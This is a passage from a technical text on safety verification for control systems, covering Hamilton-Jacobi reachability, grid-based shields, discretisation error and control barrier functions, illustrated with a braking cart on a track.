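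For the cart at p = 8 and v = 2, with time steps of 0.1 and exact slopes, V starts at 2. Its slope is −1 in p and 0 in v, so the first step lowers V by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The slope in v is then −0.1, so braking helps, and the second step lowers V by 0.19. Each further step lowers V by 0.01 less than the one before. After 20 steps V is −0.1, but the correct value is 0. Steps of 0.01 reduce the error to 0.01. A grid can therefore misclassify states near the boundary, and Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band there as uncertain. They also report that kinks smear out on the grid, even with a method that is very accurate where V is smooth.

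Solver settings also affect the computed tube. On a pursuit game with four state variables, Weekly and Bayen's default settings gave a tube more than 7% smaller than an established solver's, mainly because the two programs handled the edges of the grid differently and added different amounts of smoothing. Once the settings matched, the tubes agreed to within 0.6%.

As in a finite game, the main obstacle is the number of points, which is Mⁿ for n state variables with M points each. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the counts for M = 101: two variables need 10,201 points, four need more than 10⁸ and six need more than 10¹². Storing one number at each of 10¹² points takes several terabytes. But the work grows only linearly with the length of the horizon, because a longer horizon just adds steps (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*,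 2026).

Measured running times show the same growth. In *OptimizedDP*, Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) used a desktop processor with 16 threads, while Weekly and Bayen used a workstation graphics card. The systems and grids differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Solver | State variables | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues | 3 | 100³ = 1 million | 0.56 seconds |
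| Bui and colleagues | 4 | 60⁴ ≈ 13 million | 19 seconds |
| Bui and colleagues | 6 | 25⁶ ≈ 244 million | 24 hours |
| Weekly and Bayen | 3 | 51³ ≈ 133,000 | 0.009 seconds |
| Weekly and Bayen | 4 | 31⁴ ≈ 924,000 | 0.016 seconds |
| Weekly and Bayen | 4 | 51⁴ ≈ 6.8 million | 0.22 seconds |

The graphics card can recompute a three-variable tube about a hundred times a second, so a robot could update its safe set as the wind or the road surface changes. But Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the exponential growth remains and recommend other methods above four variables. For computations done in advance, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the usual limit at five or six variables. Even then, the grid may be too coarse. With 25 points per variable, a track 10 units long has a point only about every 0.4 units.

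Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* with a simulated racing car that has six state variables. They had to coarsen the grid, and computing V still took over 115 hours and produced a 2.4-gigabyte file. The controller based on V crashed before finishing three laps because the values interpolated between grid points were too imprecise.

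Some systems allow a smaller calculation. Two vehicles, each with a position in the plane and a heading, need six variables, but three are enough if only their relative position and heading matter. Bansal and colleagues also describe methods that split a system into overlapping subsystems. For a ten-variable model of a quadrotor near hover, this gives reachable sets without approximating the dynamics. Other systems need an approximate split that treats some variables as disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but makes the safe set smaller. For a ten-variable quadrotor flying among spherical obstacles, *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) treats a grid solution as infeasible and trains a neural network instead.

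### The over-cautious optimal control

V also defines a controller. Where V < l, the optimal control is the input that makes V rise fastest, or fall slowest, against the worst disturbance. Choi and colleagues show that where V = l, any input that keeps V from falling is optimal. V therefore never falls under optimal control, so a system that starts with V ≥ 0 stays safe.

Safety only requires V to stay at or above zero, but the optimal control is much stricter because it keeps V from falling at all. Where V = l, it must also keep l from falling, so the system may not move any closer to failure, however far away it is. Choi and colleagues conclude that this control is often too restrictive for a safety filter.

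The cart shows how restrictive it can be. At any positive speed, only full braking keeps V from falling. From p = 2 and v = 2, the optimal control stops the cart at p = 4, six units short of the wall. Coasting to p = 8, which the maximal safe set permits, would lower V by 2 per unit of time until it reached zero. Even a cart at rest ten units from the wall may not start moving towards it. At v = 0 the rate of change of V is zero for every input, but V starts to fall once the cart accelerates towards the wall.

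The braking follows from the definition of V. The score is the smallest distance to the wall, so stopping at p = 4 scores 6 and stopping at the wall scores 0. Progress along the track does not add to the score.

Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that the optimal control also tends to jump between extremes. In many models, including the cart's, the rate of change of V is linear in u, so the best input lies at one end of the allowed range. When the relevant slope changes sign, the input jumps to the other end, which can make a real machine's motion jerky. A common remedy for the excess caution is to use the optimal control only when V is close to zero, but the sudden switch can also make the motion jerky. Choi and colleagues instead multiply the payoff by a growing exponential, which lets the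 value fall at a limited rate.

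## When the finite and the continuous safe sets agree

If time advances in steps, the game algorithm, which removes states from a set, and a reachability solver, which lowers numbers on a grid, carry out the same computation. For a machine that moves continuously, their safe sets can still differ, depending on who moves first, how the engineer divides the state space into cells, what happens between time steps and whether touching the boundary counts as failure.

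### Value iteration and game solving

In discrete time, the value function does not require a differential equation. The iteration starts with V₀ = l, and each round applies

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of Vₖ(f(x, u, d)) }.

Vₖ(x) is the smallest margin that the agent can guarantee from now until k steps ahead.

In a finite game, the states with Vₖ ≥ 0 are exactly those in Wₖ, the set left after k rounds of the game algorithm. Both sets start as the constraint set. Suppose they agree after k rounds. The minimum of two numbers is at least zero exactly when both numbers are, so Vₖ₊₁(x) ≥ 0 means that x is not a failure state and that some input leads to a state with Vₖ ≥ 0 whatever the disturbance. This means x lies in both W₀ and Cpre(Wₖ). The game algorithm requires x to lie in both Wₖ and Cpre(Wₖ), which is equivalent. An agent that can force the next state into Wₖ can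 also force it into the larger set Wₖ₋₁, so no earlier round has removed x.

If the finite cart starts at p = 6 and v = 3, braking takes it to 8.5, 10 and 10.5, so its values are 4, 1.5, 0 and −0.5. The value becomes negative in round 3, when the game algorithm lowers the position limit for speed 3 from 6 to 5.5 and removes this state. If the cart starts at p = 5 and v = 2, the values are 5, 3.5 and 3, and they stay at 3 because the cart can stop three metres from the wall.

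The winning region shows only the sign of V, not the margin. If l is 1 on the constraint set and −1 on the failure set, every Vₖ takes only these two values, and value iteration becomes the game algorithm. The proof also works with any threshold c in place of zero, so the states with V ≥ c are the winning region of a game in which l < c counts as failure. A single value function therefore gives the winning regions of all these games. For the cart, V ≥ 2 gives the cautious set from the first section, in which the cart can always stop by p = 8.

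Both iterations start with too many states, so stopping them early is unsafe. The kth set guarantees safety for only k steps, which *GenSys* (2021) also proves for infinite state spaces. A cart in that set may still be unable to avoid hitting the wall at step k + 1. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) makes the same point about value functions: a state with a positive value may become unsafe in a later round. However, the iteration can start from any function that marks too many states as safe and still yield the viability kernel if it converges.

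With infinitely many states, the iteration may never finish. If the next state is 2x and the constraint is |x| ≤ 1, each round halves the interval but never reduces it to the safe set, which contains only x = 0. Even the states that survive every round may not all be safe. Suppose an agent must choose a whole number n and then survives exactly n steps. The starting state survives every round because the agent can always choose a large enough n, but it is not safe because no choice lets the agent survive forever. Without disturbances, every state that survives all rounds is safe if the dynamics are continuous and the constraint set and the set of inputs are both closed and bounded.

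### Who moves first

In the previous section's example, x changed at the rate u·d, and whichever player reacted to the other decided whether x rose or fell. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent react, whereas Choi and colleagues let the disturbance react. In viability theory, the study of systems that must stay within constraints, the safe set is called the discriminating kernel if the controller is assumed to know the current disturbance, and the leadership kernel if it is not. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) uses the discriminating kernel and contrasts it with the leadership kernel. The discriminating kernel is at least as large, since a controller that knows the disturbance can always ignore that information.

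If one input is best against every disturbance, the safe set is the same whether the controller or the disturbance chooses first. On the slippery track, where the cart may slide an extra half metre each second, full braking is best whether or not the cart slides, so the limits are 10, 9, 7 and 4 for either order of choice. The allowed actions can still differ. At p = 5 and v = 2, a controller that chooses second may coast to 7, the limit for speed 2, if the cart will not slide in the next second. A controller that chooses first has to brake because the cart might slide.

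In continuous time, the order makes no difference to the value function under Isaacs' condition, which requires that

max over u of min over d of q·f(x, u, d) = min over d of max over u of q·f(x, u, d)

for every state x and every vector q that could be a gradient of V. The condition holds if f is the sum of one term that depends on u and another that depends on d, because each player then simply optimizes its own term. The cart with an outside push is of this kind. The condition fails in the u·d example, where the left side is −|q| and the right side is |q|.

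In discrete time, it can matter whether the agent or the disturbance moves first, even when the disturbance is simply added. Suppose the next state is x + δ(u + d), where δ is the length of the step, u and d are each −1 or 1, and the agent wants to stay at x = 0. An agent that sees d before choosing u can cancel it, whereas an agent that moves first may end up 2δ away. It can then push back towards zero, so the disturbance can never carry it further than 2δ, and the advantage of moving second shrinks with the step.

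An engineer should therefore choose the order that matches what the sensors deliver before the system acts. The model of Alshiekh and colleagues can also represent partial knowledge by splitting the environment's input into a part the system observes before it acts and a part it does not.

### Cells and rounding

In the finite model, the cart could only be at multiples of half a metre, but a real cart can be anywhere on the track. The usual approach is to divide the state space into cells and play the game on the cells. An action may lead from one cell to another if it takes at least one state in the first cell to a state in the second. The environment chooses among the possible next cells, and a cell initially counts as safe only if all of it lies in the constraint set. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues prove in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) that a safe strategy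 for the cells is also safe for the original system if every state is assigned the actions of its cell.

Suppose the cart can have any position, but time still advances in seconds and speeds are still 0, 1, 2 or 3. Divide the track into one-metre cells, each including its upper end. Braking from speed 1 moves the cart half a metre, so a cart between 8 and 9 may land on either side of 9. A cart between 9 and 10 may land beyond the wall, so that whole cell is unsafe at speed 1 and the limit falls to 9. At speed 2 the cart moves 1.5 metres and may land two cells further on, so the limit is 7. At speed 3 it may land three cells further on, so the limit is 4.

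| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact limits | 10 | 9.5 | 8 | 5.5 |
| One-metre cells, rounding against the controller | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Two-metre cells, rounding against the controller | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| One-metre cells, rounding in the controller's favour | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The limits in the second row are the same as those for the slippery track, because rounding up to the end of a cell adds half a metre to each second of braking, just as the slide did. With half-metre cells there is no loss, because braking always moves the cart a whole number of cells.

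The winning cells always lie within the maximal safe set. From any state in a winning cell, the cell's action leads to a winning cell, so the union of these cells is a control invariant set that contains no failure states.

The general condition behind this argument is called a feedback refinement relation. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) defines it as a map from the real system's states to the model's states. Every input that the model allows must be available in the real system, and every real successor must map to one of the model's successors. The map from each state to its cell meets both requirements. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) proves that such a relation is necessary and sufficient for controllers designed for the model to work on the real system through this map.

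Some grid methods from viability theory instead round in the controller's favour. Liniger and Lygeros explain that the standard algorithm enlarges each possible next state into a box just big enough to contain at least one grid point. The controller may then use any grid point in the box. On a one-metre grid, a cart that lands at 10.5 can count as being at 10. This rounding produces the last row of the table, where a cart at the wall with speed 1 is wrongly counted as safe.

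The computed set still converges to the viability kernel as the time step and grid spacing shrink together, according to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), but on any given grid it generally includes states outside the kernel. *A Convergent Approximation of the Pareto Optimal Set* (2012) uses convergence in the sense of Painlevé and Kuratowski, which means that points of the approximations come arbitrarily close to every point of the kernel and do not accumulate anywhere else. This convergence does not guarantee that the set computed on any one grid is safe, because it only describes the limit as grids become finer.

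Liniger and Lygeros avoid the problem by treating the rounding error as a disturbance. If two states are at most r apart and one step can stretch distances by a factor of at most L, their successors are at most L·r apart. The game therefore adds a disturbance of up to L·r to every step. On every grid, the game's solution contains only states that can be kept safe, and it converges to the viability kernel as r goes to zero.

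A test on a miniature race track compared the standard and robust methods. The standard method marked about 35% of the grid points as safe at every resolution, while the robust method needed a fine grid to reach a similar share. On 157 million points, the standard computation took 12 hours and the robust one took 110 hours. In a simulation of 10,000 time steps, the car was off the track for three steps with the standard set and six with the robust one, which is too few to rank the methods. The guarantee covers only the simplified model used for planning, while the simulation used a fuller model of the car.

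One can also round in both directions and compare the results. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) computes two value functions on the same cells. The lower one uses a lower bound on l over each cell and assumes the worst next cell, while the upper one uses an upper bound and assumes the best. If the lower value is positive, the whole cell is safe. If the upper value is zero or negative, the whole cell is unsafe, provided the real system has only the finitely many inputs in the model. The algorithm splits the remaining cells and repeats the computation.

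For a car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle, a single pass over 1.7 million cells proved 56% of them safe and 27% unsafe, leaving 17% undecided. Standard Hamilton–Jacobi solvers compute a value for every cell but don't prove whether the cell is safe or unsafe.

Tabbara and colleagues also bound how fast the two functions approach the true value, but only for reaching a target safely, with margins at time t multiplied by βᵗ for some discount factor β below 1. If ε is half the width of a cell and L bounds the slopes of l and of the corresponding function for the target, the error is at most 2Lε/(1 − β). The proof requires that the system never leave the grid and that β times the stretching factor of the dynamics be less than 1. Such a discount would be useless for pure avoidance, because the discounted margin of a trajectory that stays safe forever tends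 to zero, so V would be zero in every safe state.

### Grid shields for hybrid systems

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden jumps. One example in the 2023 study by Brorholt and colleagues is a ball that loses a random amount of speed at each bounce. Every tenth of a second, a player decides whether to hit the ball, which must never come to rest. The hard part is finding every cell that the ball could reach from a given cell.

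On a grid of 3.6 million cells, the reachability program JuliaReach took 41 hours to bound all the successors and produced a shield that is safe by construction. On a grid with a quarter as many cells, it could not prove that any safe strategy exists. The faster method simulates the ball from a few evenly spaced points in each cell. With 16 points per cell, it took 19 minutes on the finer grid, and the shield did not fail in a million runs with an agent acting at random. But simulation can miss successors, so this shield is not proven safe. Testing did find a failure in the shield built with four points per cell on the coarser grid.

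Missed successors can hide the weakness of a coarse grid, as in the same study's voltage converter example. On the coarse grid, the algorithm produced a shield that passed every test when it used two sample points per dimension. With three or four, it found more successors and classified the starting state as unsafe. Finer grids gave a working shield in every case.

Better coordinates can help more than smaller cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a point that circles the origin, with a round obstacle in the middle. Every state outside the obstacle is safe because the point never gets closer to it. On a grid of unit squares, however, some state in each square eventually leads to an unsafe square, so the algorithm ends with no safe squares. The point's distance from the origin stays constant,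 so on a grid of angle and distance the algorithm removes nothing after the initial marking of unsafe cells.

Replacing height with mechanical energy helps in the same way for the bouncing ball. In *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), by Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, an automatic shield tool needed 1.43 million cells and 218 seconds in the original coordinates, but 1,300 cells and five seconds in the new ones.

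The corresponding coordinate for the cart is its stopping point, s = p + v²/2, which does not change under full braking. Even a single cell containing all states with s ≤ 10 gives exactly the maximal safe set. But the shield would then only let a moving cart brake, because coasting leads out of the cell from at least one state in it. Smaller cells are useful for separating the states where coasting is safe from those where it is not.

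### Between the time steps

A game that advances in steps checks the system only at those steps, and Hsu and colleagues caution that safety must also hold between them. Suppose the cart can also roll backwards and is at p = 10 with v = 0.5. Full braking for one second takes it 12.5 centimetres past the wall and back to p = 10. Both endpoints satisfy the constraint, so the state is safe in the game, with a value of 0, although its continuous value is −0.125.

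Liniger and Lygeros faced the same problem with a race car that could leave the track and return between two samples. They therefore discard any input whose continuous path leaves the track. For a value function, the corresponding update uses the smallest value of l along the whole step:

V_new(x) = max over u of min over d of min{ smallest l during the step, V_old at the next state }.

If the disturbance may also vary within the step, the resulting set may be smaller than the continuous one but cannot be larger, because a controller that changes its input only once per step is still a valid continuous controller. For linear systems, *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) finds that as more points are used to describe the set, the error in the computed volume converges to a nonzero constant caused by the time steps.

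Even when the two sets are the same, one controller may have more freedom than the other. At p = 7 and v = 2, a continuous controller can let the cart coast for half a second and then brake. A controller that must hold each input for a whole second has to slow down at once, because coasting would take the cart to p = 9, past the limit of 8 for speed 2.

### The boundary

So far l = 0, where the cart touches the wall, has counted as safe, but Tabbara and colleagues count it as failure. Under their definition, the continuous safe set loses only the states with V = 0. On the half-metre grid, the limits drop by half a metre at every speed, to 9.5, 9, 7.5 and 5. This drop shrinks as the grid becomes finer.

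The choice also affects whether robust control invariance needs to allow a small distance ε. Choi and colleagues note that an open set, which excludes its boundary, does not need ε. A finite game does not need it either, because a state in the winning region cannot be arbitrarily close to one outside.

### Requirements with memory

Like shields, value functions can enforce rules about past actions if they depend on both the physical state x and the automaton state q. Let q′ be the automaton's next state. The update becomes

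V_new(x, q) = min{ l(x, q), max over u of min over d of V_old(f(x, u, d), q′) },

with l(x, q) negative whenever the automaton has recorded a violation.

Under the earlier rule, the cart may not brake in the second after accelerating, so the automaton needs two states, "free" and "just accelerated", plus an error state. A free cart can brake at once, so V = 10 − p − v²/2 as before. A cart that has just accelerated must first coast for a second, covering v metres, so V = 10 − p − v − v²/2. At p = 8 and v = 2, the two values are 0 and −2. The position limits for a cart that has just accelerated are 8.5, 6 and 2.5 at speeds 1, 2 and 3.

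Each automaton state needs its own copy of the grid. Ten independent rules with two automaton states each would need 1,024 copies, which may be feasible for the cart but not for a vehicle whose single grid already takes days to compute. The margin also becomes harder to interpret, although the sign of V is still correct. Unlike distance to a wall, braking a second too early has no natural unit, so the engineer has to choose an arbitrary negative number for l in the error state.

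A barrier function can likewise have a separate version h_q(x) for each automaton state q. Each version must satisfy the barrier inequality while q stays the same, and any action that changes q must leave the new version at zero or above. The second condition is needed because the value can drop suddenly when q changes, as it does when the cart accelerates and is no longer allowed to brake. *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) uses discrete-time barrier functions to enforce temporal logic requirements.

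### Goals and deadlines

Adding memory does not turn every requirement into a safety property. "The cart reaches the platform within 20 seconds" is a safety property, because any violation is definite after 20 seconds. A clock in the automaton can enforce it, though this takes about 20 copies of the one-second grid. Without the deadline, the requirement is a liveness property, and V cannot enforce it, because a cart that stays at rest forever keeps V ≥ 0.

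Reaching a target safely therefore needs a different value function. Tabbara and colleagues use a second function r(x), which is positive exactly in the target set, and the update

V_new(x) = max over u of min{ l(x), max{ r(x), β·V_old(f(x, u)) } }.

V is positive exactly when the system can reach the target without failing first. The inner maximum lets the agent either take the value of already being in the target or continue. Under this update, the lower bound starts with states already in the target and rises as the algorithm finds states that can reach them. One can therefore stop the algorithm after any round and trust every positive value, whereas positive values from the safety iteration can be wrong if it stops early.

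Because of the discount, a positive lower bound on the value also limits how long the controller can take to reach the target. If r is at most 0.5, β is 0.96 and the lower bound at the present state is 0.1, the controller computed with that bound reaches the target within 39 steps. After 40 steps, the discounted reward is at most 0.5 × 0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 0.098, which is less than the guaranteed 0.1.

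## Control barrier functions and the sets they certify

Solving a game or computing V requires computation at every state, which limits both methods to a few state variables. With a control barrier function, an engineer can instead propose a formula h(x) and check a single inequality. If the inequality holds at every state where h(x) ≥ 0, those states form a control invariant set S. But S may be much smaller than the maximal safe set, and many plausible formulas fail the check.

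### From the boundary to the interior

The usual modern form of Nagumo's theorem requires dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. Nagumo's original result, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) put into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, doesn't require a function h. He proved that, for any closed set and fixed rule of motion, a solution can stay in the set for at least a short time exactly when every point of the set has other points of the set just ahead of it, almost exactly in the direction of motion. Interior points always satisfy this condition, so it only restricts the boundary.

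Konda, Ames and Coogan explain in *Characterizing Safety* that a condition imposed only on the boundary of S may make the control input jump there and become sensitive to sensor noise and modelling errors. An older alternative requires dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout S. Ames and colleagues point out that this also makes every smaller set h ≥ c invariant, so the system can never move closer to the boundary. The optimal control for V imposes the same restriction.

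The barrier inequality is a compromise between these two conditions. A differentiable function h is a control barrier function if every state in S has an admissible input such that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(h) = γh, where the constant γ is the decay rate. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero, which gives Nagumo's condition. Inside S, h may fall, and it may fall faster the larger it is.

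### Why h stays positive

Suppose the controller always chooses an input that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh. The product e^(γt)·h changes at the rate e^(γt)(dh/dt + γh), which is at least zero. The product therefore never drops below its starting value, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt).

If h starts at 6 and γ is 1, h is still at least 0.81 after two time units. The system can approach the boundary but cannot reach it in finite time.

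For other choices of α, the lower bound is the solution of the scalar equation dw/dt = −α(w) with w(0) = h(0), rather than the exponential. Nagumo's paper already contains a comparison of this kind between a system and a single equation.

A system that starts exactly on the boundary needs further assumptions, because the inequality might fail just outside S. The theorem by Ames and colleagues assumes that the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary and that the controller is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its input changes at most in proportion to the change in state. Without the second assumption, a system may have several solutions from the same starting state. For example, a point that starts at x = 0 and obeys dx/dt = 3x^(2/3) can stay there forever or move away along x = t³. With h = −x, Nagumo's condition holds at x = 0, but only the solution that stays at 0 remains in the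 set x ≤ 0.

Konda and colleagues show how to drop the gradient assumption by imposing the inequality outside S as well as inside. The functions α that still guarantee safety are those for which the lowest solution of dw/dt = −α(w) with w(0) = 0 never becomes negative. Any Lipschitz continuous α with α(0) ≤ 0 meets this condition, even if it is not increasing. They call the resulting h a minimal barrier function. It can certify sets with corners, and even single points or closed orbits, where the gradient of h has to vanish.

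The condition excludes the earlier example, in which a point crosses the boundary with h = −x³. There h falls at the rate 3|h|^(2/3). The comparison equation dw/dt = −3|w|^(2/3) has the solution w = 0 but also the lower solution w = −t³, and h follows the lower one.

Requiring an inequality throughout S is, in principle, only slightly more restrictive than requiring it on the boundary. Ames and colleagues state that, conversely, if S is closed and bounded, the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary of S, and some control law keeps the system in S, then h satisfies the barrier inequality for some α.

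### The largest set a barrier function can certify

If h is a control barrier function and S contains no failure states, S is a safe set, so it lies inside the maximal safe set. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) distinguishes a candidate, whose sign only defines a set, from a valid barrier function, which satisfies the inequality and whose set lies inside the viability kernel. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a system that follows a fixed motion policy.

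A differentiable V would certify the whole maximal safe set. Over an infinite horizon, the variational inequality implies that some input keeps V from falling, so dV/dt ≥ 0 ≥ −γV wherever V ≥ 0, and V satisfies the barrier inequality for every γ. If its gradient is nonzero on the boundary, the invariance theorem applies to the whole set. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) uses a similar argument to turn a value function into a barrier function for the entire viability kernel. But most value functions have kinks and need a version of the theory for non-differentiable functions.

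The cart's value function is differentiable, so it certifies every safe state. At v = 2, V = 8 − p, and coasting lowers V by 2 per unit of time. The barrier inequality allows this as long as γV ≥ 2, so the cart may coast to p = 6 with γ = 1 and to p = 7.5 with γ = 4. Here γ changes the allowed actions but not the certified set.

### Hand-made barriers for the cart

Without V, an engineer has to guess h, and the obvious guess is the constraint function, h = 10 − p. This function already failed Nagumo's test because u does not affect its derivative. The barrier inequality becomes v ≤ γ(10 − p), and no input can satisfy it if the cart is going faster than that.

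Adding the speed gives h = 10 − p − v, with dh/dt = −v − u. Hard enough braking can now make dh/dt as large as necessary. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) make the general point in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that any differentiable h is a control barrier function if the inputs are unlimited and u affects dh/dt in every state.

This guess also fails because the cart's brakes are limited. At p = 7 and v = 3, h is zero and still falls at a rate of 2 under full braking. The cart needs 4.5 units of track to stop and has only 3. The set h ≥ 0 therefore contains states from which a crash is unavoidable, so h cannot serve as a safety certificate.

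A flatter line works if the controller also enforces a speed limit of 3. Take

h = (10 − p)/3 − v,

which requires the cart to be at least three time units from the wall at its present speed. Ames and colleagues use a barrier of the same form to keep a small robot car a minimum time behind the vehicle in front. For the cart, dh/dt = −v/3 − u. Under full braking this is 1 − v/3, which is not negative at any speed up to 3, so h is valid for every γ. A cart at rest can simply stay there.

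Over the region 0 ≤ p ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 3, the hand-made barrier certifies an area of 16.5, about 65% of the maximal safe set's area of 25.5. The stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, but the three-unit rule reserves track in proportion to speed. At speed 3, it reserves 9 units, although the cart needs only 4.5 to stop. At p = 8, it limits the speed to 0.67, although the cart could still stop from a speed of 2.

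An advantage of the spare braking capacity is that the cart can return to the certified set after leaving it. At p = 9 and v = 1 the cart is outside the set, with h = −0.67, but full braking raises h and brings it back. Xu and colleagues prove that a barrier function makes its set attractive in this way if the inequality also holds in a region around the set, so the system can recover when a disturbance pushes it slightly outside. The cart cannot recover from outside the maximal safe set given by V, because every state there leads to a crash.

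### Higher-order barriers

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate h before u appears. The trouble with 10 − p is that its relative degree is two, since its first derivative is −v and its second is −u. Most constraints on a machine's position have the same problem because motors and brakes act on acceleration.

Higher-order constructions apply the barrier inequality repeatedly. For relative degree two, one defines

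φ = dh/dt + γ₁h

and chooses inputs such that dφ/dt ≥ −γ₂φ. If φ starts at or above zero, it stays there, which means that dh/dt ≥ −γ₁h. The same argument then keeps h at or above zero. The certified set contains only states where both h and φ are non-negative.

For the cart, φ = γ₁(10 − p) − v, and γ₁ = 1/3 gives exactly the hand-made barrier. A larger γ₁ would enlarge the set, but full braking at speed 3 could then no longer stop φ from decreasing at the boundary. Lowering the speed limit allows a larger γ₁ but excludes fast states. A limit of about 2.58 gives the largest certified area, 17.2.

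Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe the same trade-off between decay rates that restrict the controller early and rates that make it short-sighted. Their definition assumes unlimited inputs, so an engineer has to check separately that the actual inputs suffice. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) builds input limits into a sequence of functions, but certifies only the intersection of the functions' sets.

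Choi and colleagues also warn that a barrier filter can keep h positive while driving variables that h does not measure towards infinity, even in a system that would have stayed bounded without the filter. They give conditions under which the whole state stays bounded.

### Where the input has no effect

The relative degree can also change between states. The input affects dV/dt when the cart is moving towards the wall, but not when it is at rest. The barrier inequality therefore allows full acceleration when the cart is at rest against the wall.

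A filter that reacted instantly would apply full braking as soon as the cart moved, but a real controller updates its input at intervals. If the interval is 0.1 time units, the cart accelerates for 0.1, then brakes and stops 0.01 past the wall. The invariance theorem does not apply here because it requires a Lipschitz continuous controller, and the filter's output jumps at this state. Xu and colleagues prove that, if inputs are unlimited and u affects dh/dt everywhere, the smallest input that satisfies the inequality is Lipschitz continuous in the state.

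Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2025) show in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* that such states are common. If S is closed and bounded, the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary of S, and the input always pushes the state in the same directions, then u has no effect on dh/dt in at least one state on that boundary. The cart's input, for example, moves the state only in the v direction. If S is a smooth, closed region in the plane of p and v, the gradient at its rightmost point, which is the point closest to the wall, is parallel to the p axis, so a change in v has no immediate effect on h there.

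Brunke and colleagues simulated a system with the same dynamics as the cart and the elliptical safe set p² + 2v² ≤ 1. The proposed input was always −1, and the allowed inputs ranged from −2 to 2. Even though the filter updated 10,000 times per second, it made the input switch rapidly, and the system left the safe set.

They fix this by using two barriers that are never insensitive to the input at the same state, so at least one always restricts it. The two new ellipses overlapped in a region inside the original set, and using them kept the system safe without rapid switching. A real quadrotor with 60 updates per second likewise left the safe set and oscillated with one barrier but stayed inside with two.

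Using two barriers makes the certified set smaller and the search harder, because some input must satisfy both inequalities at once. The proof also requires a margin to account for the time between updates. At 100 updates per second, the margins in the simulation were so large that no input satisfied the inequalities. Without the margins, the two-barrier filter still behaved well, but the guarantee no longer applied.

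The cart's hand-made barrier avoids the problem because the coefficient of u in its derivative is always −1. At the wall, the barrier forbids any acceleration. The barrier's set has a corner there instead of a smooth edge.

### Searching for a polynomial

A computer can take over the guessing if the dynamics, the constraint function l and the unknown h are all polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative, and a convex optimization method called semidefinite programming can search for such polynomials efficiently. Ames and colleagues start from a known polynomial controller β, such as one that always brakes. They look for h, positive constants a and ε, and sums of squares s₁ and s₂ such that both

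−h − ε + s₁·l and dh/dt + a·h − s₂·h

are sums of squares, where dh/dt is the rate under β. The first condition makes h negative wherever l is negative, so the certified set contains no failure states. The second makes dh/dt ≥ −a·h wherever h ≥ 0, which is the barrier inequality.

For the cart, take β = −1, ε = 0.1 and h = 9.9 − p − v²/2. With s₁ = 1, the first expression is v²/2, a square. Under full braking dh/dt is zero, so the second expression is zero with s₂ = a. Both conditions hold, and h certifies an area of 25.2 out of 25.5. It leaves out some carts rolling away from the wall. No polynomial can equal V, because V changes formula at v = 0.

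The cart is an unusually easy example. In general, a·h and s₂·h are each a product of two unknowns, which the optimization method cannot handle. The usual solution is to fix one factor, solve for the other and alternate, but this may end with a set that is far from the largest. The engineer must also choose the degree of h in advance, and some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the search can miss valid barriers.

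### Barriers from a backup manoeuvre

Another method starts with a manoeuvre that is likely to keep the system safe, such as emergency braking. Ames and colleagues define h(x) as the smallest value that l takes if the system carries out this manoeuvre starting from x. This is the definition of V without the maximum over controls, so h cannot exceed V. The construction respects input limits because the manoeuvre uses only admissible inputs.

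The certified set depends on the manoeuvre. If the cart brakes fully until it stops, the certified set is the maximal safe set. Braking at half strength doubles the stopping distance to v² and reduces the set's area from 25.5 to 21.

In practice, an engineer simulates the manoeuvre for a finite time T and requires it to end in a small set already known to be safe, called the backup set. Suppose the backup set contains the states in which the cart is at rest on the track. With full braking and T = 2, no state with a speed above 2 qualifies, and the states that do qualify cover an area of 18.7. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) applies this approach to vehicles with limited inputs.

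Two recent papers enlarge the certified set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) uses sum-of-squares programs to find more states from which a controller can safely reach the original backup set, then uses those states as a larger backup set. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines the safe sets of several backup barriers.

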